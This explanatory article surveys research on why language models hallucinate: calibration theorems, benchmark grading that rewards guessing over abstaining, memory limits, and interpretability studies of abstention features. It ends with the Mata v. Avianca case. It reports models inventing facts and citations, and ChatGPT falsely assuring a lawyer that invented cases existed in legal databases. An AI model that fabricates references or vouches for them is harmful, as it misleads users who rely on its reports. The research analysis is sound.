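Pretraining tends to reduce that kind of mismatch. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying every probability above the threshold by the same factor, then rescaling all the probabilities to total 100%. They show that δ equals the rate at which the loss changes as this factor moves away from 1. If δ is not zero, moving the factor slightly in one direction would reduce the loss, and a model flexible enough to make that adjustment will probably have made it by the end of training.

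The errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of text. The proof doesn't depend on transformers or on writing one token at a time, so a system that produced whole answers at once would make the same errors.

The inequality predicts little on its own, though, because it only links one unknown error rate to another. To get a number from it, Kalai and colleagues need a kind of fact for which they can show that any model must get at least a certain share of the quiz wrong.

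### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays suit this purpose because no pattern connects people with their dates of birth. The number comes from a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of the 100 sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species that appear there only once, then about 20% of future sightings will be of species that aren't in the notebook.

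Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is then 20%, which provides an estimate that about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthday is missing from the text. A calibrated pretrained model can only guess those birthdays, so it should get roughly 20% of birthday questions wrong, or more. Even a model that remembered every birthday in its training text would make these errors, because they concern people whose birthdays it never saw.

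The exact statement has several correction terms:

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. For each question c, |E_c| is the number of possible wrong answers, and the formula uses the smallest value, which is 364 for birthdays. The inequality holds with at least 99% probability.

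With only 10,000 statements, the third term is about 0.90, so the theorem gives no useful minimum, though 20% is still a reasonable estimate. With 100 million statements, including 20 million one-offs, the term shrinks to 0.015 and the guaranteed minimum is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated algorithm would get only about 20% wrong in this case, so the minimum could not be raised much.

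The singleton rate is a share of statements, not people. If 2,000 people's birthdays appear once each and another 8,000 people's appear ten times each, the text contains 82,000 statements, and the singleton rate is only 2.4%. The error rate also weights questions by how often they occur in the text, so famous people, whose birthdays the model is likely to get right, count for more.

The theorem also assumes that the answers are random and unrelated, that the training text contains no errors, that each answer has only one wording, and that people's questions follow the same distribution as the training examples. The web meets none of these conditions exactly. Kalai and colleagues expect real conditions to raise the error rate. That is plausible for errors in the text and varied wordings, but users who mostly asked about famous people would see fewer errors than the theorem suggests.

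Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, which fits the theory well because training text mentions every capital many times. Miao and Kearns tested the relationship between hallucination, singleton rate and calibration in experiments, and Kalai and colleagues say the results largely support it.

Models are notorious for inventing references to books and papers, but rarity in the training text explains these errors less well. Authors list their work on web pages and CVs, and other authors cite it, so few publications should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a poor model, one that represents a certain kind of information badly even when the training text contains plenty of it. An extreme case is a trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from just the two before it. It makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of"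 and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time about whether "her mind" or "his mind" follows.

Spelling causes a similar problem for current models. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as individual letters. The company's reasoning model R1, which writes out the letters one by one before it answers, counts them reliably.

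The idea of a poor model is reasonable, but researchers could use it to explain any error that rarity doesn't, unless they can show independently what the model represents badly.

### What happens to calibration after pretraining

All these minimum error rates apply to a calibrated model, and post-training can change a model's calibration. By a stricter standard than δ, a model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. In 2023, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, comparing the probability the model gave each option, A to D, with how often that option was correct. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning but not afterwards.

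In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a short talk about the same research, Vempala presents this as the result to expect from the theorem, since post-training reduced both hallucination and calibration. A model that makes no errors on unlearnable facts must have a large δ, like the imaginary model that always says "I don't know".

However, a poorly calibrated model does not necessarily make fewer errors. A model that gave a 90% probability to 3 July being Kalai's birthday would also have a δ of about 0.9, and it would usually be wrong. The GPT-4 test can't distinguish caution from this kind of overconfidence, because none of its four options allowed the model to decline to answer. The test also covers only one model, from 2023.

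### Exams that reward a guess

Post-training doesn't have to preserve calibration, so developers could use it to teach a model to abstain when its answer is probably wrong. But Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary grading gives them little reason to do so. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Even a random date, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. A search tool doesn't change this, because guessing still has the higher expected score when the search finds nothing.

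If errors carry a penalty of L points, a model with a probability p of being right should expect to score

$$p - L(1-p)$$

and should answer only if this is above zero, which happens when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, and the 60% guess now scores 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6. These are the average scores for answering at three levels of confidence:

| Penalty for an error | Answer if confidence is above | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
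|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they checked give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6.

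Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of them. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, o4-mini would average −0.56 points per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05.

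Earlier versions of the SAT penalized wrong answers, as have several Indian entrance exams. Students know about the penalty before they decide whether to guess, but language models usually receive the question without the scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state in the question how many points a model loses for an error or earns for abstaining. The same model can then guess freely on one test and abstain more often on another. When they told both OpenAI models that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini declined just 1.5% of the questions and got 76.7% wrong, while its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

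They propose adding these rubrics to the benchmarks developers already compete on. They think a separate hallucination benchmark would do less, because a cautious model would still lose points on all the others.

To see whether open rubrics would encourage developers to reduce hallucinations, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Otherwise, its first answer counted. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy (GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%), so a developer interested only in accuracy would leave it out. With an open rubric and a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score, and GPT-5's went from 0.18 to 0.30.

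The safeguard also slightly raised scores when the open rubric had no penalty. That result is less impressive because, in that condition, the researchers replaced the abstention step with an instruction to pick the better of the two answers, which removed the reason for accuracy to fall.

The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not enough to avoid losing points. Without the safeguard, all four had negative average scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

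The scoring argument convincingly explains why a developer might prefer a model that guesses. It explains less well what causes the guessing, because Kalai and colleagues changed the instructions and the grading but did not train a model under the new rules. OpenAI accepts in its post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed tests also differ from ordinary use, since few people state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a chatbot a question.

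### Claims that hallucination is unavoidable

Better incentives may reduce hallucination, but several mathematical results seem to rule out eliminating it this way. According to *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026), Xu and colleagues (2024) treat language models as computable functions and derive hallucination from the limits of what such functions can compute. One such limit is that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever.

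For a system that can abstain, such a result makes hallucination unavoidable only if every response other than the correct answer counts as a hallucination, including an honest "I don't know." A system that must always answer "stops" or "runs forever" will sometimes be wrong, but one that may also say "I don't know" can avoid every false statement by leaving some questions unanswered.

Kalai and colleagues answer claims that hallucination is inevitable with a simple counterexample. A program with a calculator and a list of questions and answers could give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and it would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be a poor substitute for an assistant, but it shows that a system can avoid hallucination. Vempala likewise says that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

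Another result, by Karpowicz (2025), resembles the theorems in voting theory that no voting system can have several attractive properties at once. Guo and Li summarise it as showing that a language model cannot eliminate hallucination while keeping certain other desirable properties. If so, a model can still avoid hallucination, for example by abstaining on everything, but it must then lack at least one of those properties.

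The theorems of Kalai and colleagues likewise allow for a model that makes no errors, provided it stops matching the distribution of its training text.

### When memory runs out

Guo and Li's own theorem is harder to avoid by abstaining, although they simplify the problem in the model's favour. They assume a finite list of facts, all of which the model sees in training, and count every other claim as false. Strangers' birthdays are no longer a problem, because the model should reject any claim that isn't on the list. The only remaining difficulty is the model's limited memory for facts that follow no pattern.

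Programmers know this problem from Bloom filters, compact data structures that check whether an item is on a list. A Bloom filter never misses an item that is on the list, but to save memory it accepts some items that are not. Guo and Li prove that something similar is the most efficient solution for a model that estimates the probability of each claim being true, using the same kind of logarithmic loss as in pretraining. All the true claims get the same high score. Most false claims get a score of zero, but a fraction q of them get exactly the same score as the true ones:

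$$q = 2^{-b}$$

Here b is the memory available per fact, in bits. (In the general theorem, the minimum memory per fact is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here the distributions are the model's scores for true and for false claims.)

Suppose a thousand of a billion possible claims are true, and the model has 10 bits of memory for each true one. Then q, the fraction of false claims that score as high as the facts, is 1/1,024, which comes to nearly a million false claims. Forgetting some of the facts would also save memory, but less efficiently under this loss.

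The false claims that the model accepts have the same score as the facts, so any confidence threshold that removes them also removes the facts. Other rules for deciding what to accept can reduce the number of false claims, but with the same memory they must reject more true ones. When the number of possible claims is unlimited, a model can avoid all false claims only if it has unlimited memory or rejects everything.

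This is consistent with the example of the question-and-answer program, which has enough memory to store its list exactly. In the example with a billion claims, exact storage would take about 21 bits per fact. Current models have billions of weights, but Guo and Li argue that only a small share of that capacity is available for isolated facts. Grammar, reasoning and other regular patterns take up most of it because learning them reduces the loss more. A search tool avoids the limit by keeping the facts outside the weights.

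Researchers tested the theory by training very small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As the theory predicted, the models gave some unlisted strings the same high scores as listed ones. For one model with about one weight per string, the difference between the set of scores for listed strings and the set for unlisted strings was about 12% larger than the theoretical minimum for the errors it made. When the researchers penalised the models more heavily in training for missing a listed string, the models accepted many more unlisted ones.

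They then trained a small set of additional weights for Qwen3.5-2B, an existing language model, on 10,000 long numbers, some random and others ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The results were between 14% and 22% above the minimum. The model's earlier training made it learn faster but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off.

These experiments support the theorem well for a model that judges whether an item is on a list. They are less direct evidence about an assistant that writes out a birthday when asked, because the question names the person and the model does not have to rate every possible claim. Some of the small models also spread their scores more widely than the theory predicts.

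### Wrong answers despite having the facts

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, look for a failure distinct from missing facts and limited memory, in which the model has the relevant information but a stronger association overrides it. In one of their examples, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because short distances and walking often appear together in text, although the person needs to bring the car.

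In their theory, the association that leads to the right answer competes with a more common one that acts as a shortcut. If the text linked special relativity with Einstein nine times as often as it made the association needed for the correct answer, the odds would be at least about nine to one in favour of "Einstein", even in a question about a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity.

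To derive this, Hu and colleagues assume that the rest of the question doesn't change the relative weight of the two associations. This assumption is strong, and the result depends mostly on it, because it means that the model ignores the decisive word "not". They acknowledge that the assumption can fail when the model has often seen the two associations together and has learned from context which one matters.

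In one experiment, researchers wrote a description that broadly fitted two similar scientists and added a fact that ruled one of them out. They asked GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models 2,925 such questions, in eight configurations and without web search. In a version that gave the scientists' names and relied on the model to recall facts about them, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Models made many of these errors even when they could supply the relevant facts about each scientist in answer to separate questions.

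Another test used 500 everyday choices like the one about the car wash, and each question contained the information needed to choose correctly. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The researchers designed both sets of questions around tempting shortcuts, so the rates are not typical of ordinary use.

Neither kind of failure depends on a fact being rare or on the model running out of memory for it. Abstention would avoid these errors only if the model gave the wrong answer a low probability, and the theory predicts a high one when the shortcut is strong. With a penalty of 3 for errors, a model that was 90% confident that walking to the car wash was the right answer would still recommend it. The tests forced a choice between two options, so they do not measure how often the models would have declined to answer if they could.

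## Deciding whether to answer a question about an unknown athlete

Michael Batkin is an invented name. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, it added "Pickleball" and explained that pickleball combines elements of tennis, badminton and table tennis. When they asked it in its role as an assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

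The model had the same weights both times, and only the prompt format differed. Pretraining favours guesses like "pickleball" because a sentence like this one usually ends with the name of a sport. Post-training taught the model to hold such guesses back when it writes as the assistant. The researchers wanted to know how it does this for Batkin while still answering questions about real athletes.

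### Declining by default

In an attribution graph for the first token of the apology, features related to sports raise the scores of sport names. They compete with a group of "can't answer" features, which raise the score of an apology. In other conversations, the "can't answer" features are active when the assistant questions a user's premise or says that it lacks information. For Batkin, they outweighed the sports features.

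The "can't answer" features are active by default because they receive input from features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, and these name features also seem to switch on whenever a name appears. The model therefore declines unless something switches the "can't answer" features off, so it doesn't have to detect that it has no information about Batkin.

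Michael Jordan's name activates features specific to him, which activate more general features for known people and known answers. These general features inhibit the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

To test this account, the researchers activated the known-answer features while Haiku processed the question about Batkin. Haiku stopped apologizing and named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited the same features during the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

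Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, although the graph suggests that it should help. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity to produce interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### A paper that Andrej Karpathy did not write

Haiku's default caution failed on a question about Andrej Karpathy. When asked to name one of his papers, Haiku answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field, deep learning, that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the Haiku study, the model replied that it could not confidently name one.

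The known-answer features were inactive for Batson, but several were active for Karpathy, though less so than for Jordan. When the researchers strongly inhibited these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined to answer. So Haiku had apparently recognised Karpathy's name, and this was enough to suppress the "can't answer" features even though the model could not recall any of his papers.

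Invented scores show how a little recognition can be worse than none. Suppose declining starts with a score of 6 and loses a point for each point of recognition, and the model gives whichever reply scores higher:

| Question | Recognition | Score for declining | Score for the best candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | 0 | 6 | 3 (a random sport) | Declines |
| A paper by Karpathy | 3 | 3 | 4 (a famous paper in his field) | Wrong answer |
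| Jordan's sport | 6 | 0 | 8 (basketball) | Right answer |

Haiku seems to treat familiarity with a person as a sign that it has the particular fact. This usually works, because training text that frequently mentions someone tends to contain the facts people ask about. It fails when the name is common in the text but the requested fact is rare or absent.

### Earlier evidence that models can predict their own success

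Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had already tested whether a model can tell in advance which questions it will answer correctly. They used Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and measured the share that were right. They then added a small output to the model and trained it to predict that share from the question alone, calling the prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know".

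They measured its quality with AUROC, the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. For the largest model, training on other subjects made a considerable difference:

| Type of question | Trained on trivia only | Also trained on arithmetic, story endings and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
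| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| The end of a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing a Python function | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

P(IK) also changed when the researchers supplied documents, although they had trained it only on questions without documents. When they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the context raised it to 78%.

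A model could make such predictions by judging how hard a question is for anyone, without any information about its own knowledge. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of 12 billion weights on different text. On questions that only the first model got right, its average P(IK) was 46% and the second model's was 41%. On questions that only the second got right, the first model's average was 41% and the second's was 48%. Each model therefore had some information about its own knowledge, but the differences were only five and seven percentage points.

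In the same study, models judged answers they had already written. Answers that a model rated more than 50% likely to be true were correct substantially more often than its answers overall, and the gap was wider for larger models.

### Features for known and unknown names

These experiments showed that a signal existed, but not what it looked like inside the network. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for it in Google's Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion weights) and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active for one group and inactive for the other.

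The best of these features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. In the smaller Gemma model, a known-name feature was active for "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine", while an unknown-name feature was active for "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and "Michael Joordan". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name features were active more often and the known-name features less often, as the researchers expected.

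The researchers had found the Gemma features in models without post-training. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature in the assistant version of the smaller model, it declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. When they changed the weights so that no component could write to that feature's direction, the model declined far less often. Post-training had apparently led the model to use an existing signal to decide when to decline. The interventions had weaker effects in the 8- and 9-billion-weight models.

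The unknown-name feature makes a refusal more likely and also makes facts harder to retrieve. The attention components that move facts from a name to the end of the prompt attend less to unknown names than to known ones, and strengthening the feature reduced their attention even to a familiar name.

Among questions the assistant attempted, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than right ones. In ordinary text, the feature responds to passages about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. It predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732, which is far from reliable, but it is useful evidence that a model can have an internal signal of a likely error and still give the wrong answer.

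### Measuring the choice before the first word

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why such warnings so often fail. They tested ten assistant models with 3 to 14 billion weights, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, on three benchmarks that each mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions in KUQ have no definitive answer. In SQuAD 2.0, they come with a passage that looks relevant but doesn't contain the answer. In MuSiQue, they require several documents, one of which is missing.

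The researchers divided the vocabulary into tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as the start of "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and all other tokens. Before the model writes anything, they compare the highest score in each set:

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in C} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in A} z_t(x)$$

Here z_t(x) is the score of token t after prompt x, A is the set of abstention tokens, and C is the set of all other tokens. The result is the commit-abstain margin. The model leans towards answering if the margin is zero or above, and towards abstaining if it is negative. For example, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights has a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question. By the softmax formula, its most probable first token for an answer is about 26 times as probable as its most probable first token for an abstention.

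The margin's sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with a mean AUROC of 0.811 (range 0.640 to 0.913) over the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. But on average the margin was still zero or above for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-weight Qwen model to 41% for the smallest Gemma.

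So the margin tends to be lower when a question has no answer, but it often stays above zero. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe hallucination on these questions as a failure of control, not knowledge. Their data support this description for many errors, but with an AUROC of 0.811, the margin is still misleading on many questions.

### A correction that comes late

The margin can be broken down, because every attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) and every MLP layer adds its own contribution to the running total from which the model computes its scores:

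$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x)$$

Component k contributes v_k, and κ covers a few remaining terms. A positive contribution pushes the model towards answering, and a negative one pushes it towards abstaining.

To find the components that matter, the researchers gave each one a dial between 0 and 1 and adjusted the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They repeated this twice, once with added pressure to turn every dial up and once with pressure to turn every dial down. Most dials moved in the direction of the pressure. The Commit-Abstain Circuit consists of the few components whose dials didn't, a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

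On unanswerable questions, contributions towards answering built up through roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstained. The total then dropped sharply below zero if the model abstained. When it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell, but not enough to cancel the earlier rise. All this happened while the model was computing the first token, so the correction came in the late layers, before the model had written anything.

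It also appears to be weak. Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold reduced wrongly attempted answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised unnecessary abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the commitment components had the opposite effect, and at tenfold it almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions. Amplifying the abstention components did not do the same for wrongly attempted answers, even at a thousandfold. Such extreme settings overwhelm nearly everything else in the network, so the threefold results are a better guide to how these components normally work.

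The names of the two groups are somewhat misleading, because the researchers sorted components by how differently they contribute on answerable and unanswerable questions, not by whether they push towards an answer. When they removed the commitment components, models switched from abstaining to answering much more often than the reverse (31.7% versus 3.4%). The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions much less well. These components evidently help to distinguish the two kinds of question and don't just drive the model to answer. The late drop in the margin is therefore better supported than the idea that the two groups work against each other.

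Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the circuit's contributions to decide when a model should abstain. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and it reduced unnecessary abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar classifier that used randomly chosen components from outside the circuit was hardly better than the margin. But an existing method that uses a model's full internal activity reached about 79%, so the circuit is a compact source of this information but not the only one.

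The study covers questions that nobody could answer from the material available. A question about a stranger's birthday does have an answer, but the model lacks it. Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, so the 27% doesn't estimate how often models make up facts about obscure people.

### Models that answer by default

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a study dated November 2026, does include obscure facts. It mainly examines Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights, on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The results depended heavily on when the fact dated from:

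| Subject of the question | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact from before the training cutoff | 89 | 54 | 0 |
| Obscure fact from before the cutoff | 51 | 102 | 0 |
| Fact from after the cutoff | 95 | 246 | 147 |

Qwen never declined a question about an older fact, however obscure. When asked who won best actor at the 1968 Academy Awards, it confidently named someone other than Rod Steiger, the actual winner. Nearly all its refusals began with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and nearly every question about a recent fact included a year. A recent date, rather than a gap in the model's knowledge, seems to trigger the refusals.

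Qwen attempts an answer by default and declines only as an exception, the reverse of what Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku. Kazei searched 32,768 features for one that marked confabulation and found none, which fits the idea that a confabulation is an ordinary attempt in which the fact is missing. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Haiku, declining 97.5% of the questions about recent facts that it failed to answer correctly.

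Kazei could also push Qwen towards refusing by changing its internal activity just before the first token. This was tested on 30 questions that Qwen had previously got wrong. With a strong push, nearly all the replies began with a refusal phrase, but only about 30% were real refusals. In the others, the model wrote something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer anyway. Forcing it to start with those words had about the same effect. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and did not bring out hidden correct ones. The intervention changed how a reply began but not whether the model had the fact.

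A researcher who predicts errors from a model's internal activity may only be detecting features of the question's text, such as a recent year. Kazei compared each prediction with one based only on the question's text and category. Using Qwen's internal activity improved predictions of whether a failed answer would be a refusal or a confabulation by 7.4 percentage points, and predictions of whether an answer would be right by about 3 points or less. On PopQA, a separate set of factual questions, the improvement for predicting correctness was 4.4 points for Qwen and 24.9 for Llama. The same caution applies to the Commit-Abstain Circuit, since a question's wording may reveal that it has no definitive answer.

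The study is small, and Kazei did not systematically check the reference answers. An automated audit of the 400 questions about recent facts flagged 22 as having a wrong answer or a false premise. Qwen also graded the replies, although its grades mostly matched those Google's research tool gave independently using web search.

### Whether the findings carry over to the largest models

Some of the evidence suggests that these findings hold across models. Using different methods, researchers found features for known and unknown names in Gemma, Llama and Haiku. The Commit-Abstain Circuit appeared in all ten models, and larger models in the same family generally had a clearer margin. Nguyen and colleagues also found it in Gemma and Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion weights, where their classifier improved accuracy on new benchmarks by 6.3 points.

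But small open models and flagship assistants differ in more than size. Qwen3-4B has more than twice as many weights as Qwen3-1.7B, yet its internal signal of correctness on PopQA was only about 1.4 points stronger. Llama 3.2 3B is smaller than Qwen3-4B but had a far stronger signal. Kazei says post-training is the likely reason, because Meta trained its Llama 3 models to decline questions that they had confidently answered wrongly. Companies can change such training between releases, so researchers would have to test each flagship model to find out whether it answers or declines by default.

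These experiments also examine the choice at the first token of a direct answer. Kazei switched off Qwen's written reasoning. A model that reasons or searches the web first has more chances to detect missing information, although Nguyen and colleagues cite evaluations in which neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably fixed the problem.

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, studied larger models through their replies alone. They asked 36 frontier and near-frontier models about 4,685 people, tools and other subjects, and told the models to reply "unknown" if they did not recognise one. A separate model checked each reply for a correct, specific fact that the question did not give away. On average, only about one model in eight passed this check for a gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and almost none passed it for an invented person.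 When Li and Shi asked models to report what they could recall, the reports followed how prominent a subject was likely to be in training text, not what the particular model could recall. Kadavath's results had a similar weakness, in that a model's estimate of its own knowledge mostly reflected how hard the question was.

### Why half-known subjects are riskier

If a model's decision to answer depends largely on how familiar the subject is, the riskiest questions are about subjects on which it has only partial information. The familiar name makes the model less likely to decline, and it has plenty of related material for a guess. Users are also less likely to spot such a guess. They would question an answer that gave chess as an unknown athlete's sport, but could easily believe that Karpathy wrote a famous deep-learning paper he had no part in.

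In the Karpathy example, the model had the right person but the wrong paper. The material can also come from a different person. Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, describe a question about Elon Ganor, who is less famous than Elon Musk. The model was familiar with the words "Elon" and "tech", and their association with Musk was strong enough to override the rest of the name, so it confused Ganor with Musk.

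Bhatia and colleagues measure this competition by dividing the strength of the connections that support the correct reading by the strength of all active connections. If the connections to Ganor had a strength of 2 and those to Musk a strength of 6, the score would be 2/8, or 0.25. The researchers report a correlation of −0.863 between a model's average score and its hallucination rate. But they calculate the score from the final layer, where the winning association has nearly become the answer, so a low score describes the error more than it explains it. Their tracing of earlier layers is more informative. In a question where "bank" meant the side of a river, a competing association with money appeared at layer 15 and had taken over by layer 28.

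Li and Shi's results suggest that half-known subjects are common among the people behind famous software. The models recognised 87% of open-source software projects on average, and a project by an independent creator was generally better known than its creator. Only about one model in ten recognised the engineers credited on the DeepSeek-V3 report. A question about the person behind a famous program therefore combines a familiar project with a biography that the model may lack. Li and Shi counted both refusals and invented biographies as failures to recognise someone, so their scores do not show how often the models guessed.

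There is still little direct evidence that half-known subjects cause more errors than unknown ones. Four of Qwen's five most confident confabulations concerned obscure facts that had probably appeared in its training text, but five examples prove little, and its average confidence was slightly lower on the obscure questions than on the others. Ferrando and colleagues discarded every name about which a model got some facts right but too few to count as known, and those are the cases that would test the idea. The Karpathy example remains the best evidence for the mechanism, because changing the recognition features changed Haiku's decision. A model like Qwen answers by default, so a familiar name has less effect on whether it answers, and it could be just as unreliable about a complete stranger.

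## References to papers and court cases that do not exist

In March 2023 a New York law firm filed a brief that relied on court decisions nobody could find. The firm's client, Roberto Mata, was suing the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because it missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, an airline liability treaty. In the brief, the firm argued that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit, and it quoted several decisions that supposedly supported this.

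Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) sets out how this happened. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the brief, normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue the bankruptcy point, and it did so without naming any cases. He then told it to "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and it supplied names, citations and excerpts. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading any of the decisions.

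Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find most of the cases. The court couldn't either, and ordered Schwartz's firm to provide copies. Schwartz had searched for the main one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, without success, but he told the judge it had never occurred to him that ChatGPT could make up a case. In April the firm submitted ChatGPT-written excerpts from six decisions that do not exist. Judge Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to every judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed an invented opinion. He criticized their conduct after Avianca's warning more harshly than the original mistake.

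The *Varghese* opinion looks genuine at a glance. It has a docket number and a panel of three real judges, two of whom sit on the court that supposedly decided the case. But it starts as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese that the airline refused to let him board an overbooked flight from Bangkok. He files for one kind of bankruptcy and is later described as being in another. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as a precedent.

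Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main legal databases, and it gave a similar assurance about the other cases. *Varghese* is in neither database, so ChatGPT can't have found it there. Its reply was a likely continuation of a conversation that already treated the case as real, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying the 1 was a likely explanation of a sum. Asking a model whether its own reference is real is therefore a poor check.

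### A citation, part by part

The full citation was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). After the parties come the volume (925), the series of law reports (F.3d, the third series of the Federal Reporter), the first page (1339), the court (the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit) and the year. A language model writes these from left to right, so the probability of the whole citation is a product:

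$$p(\text{citation}) = p(\text{parties} \mid q) \times p(\text{volume, series} \mid q, \text{parties}) \times p(\text{page} \mid \dots) \times p(\text{court, year} \mid \dots)$$

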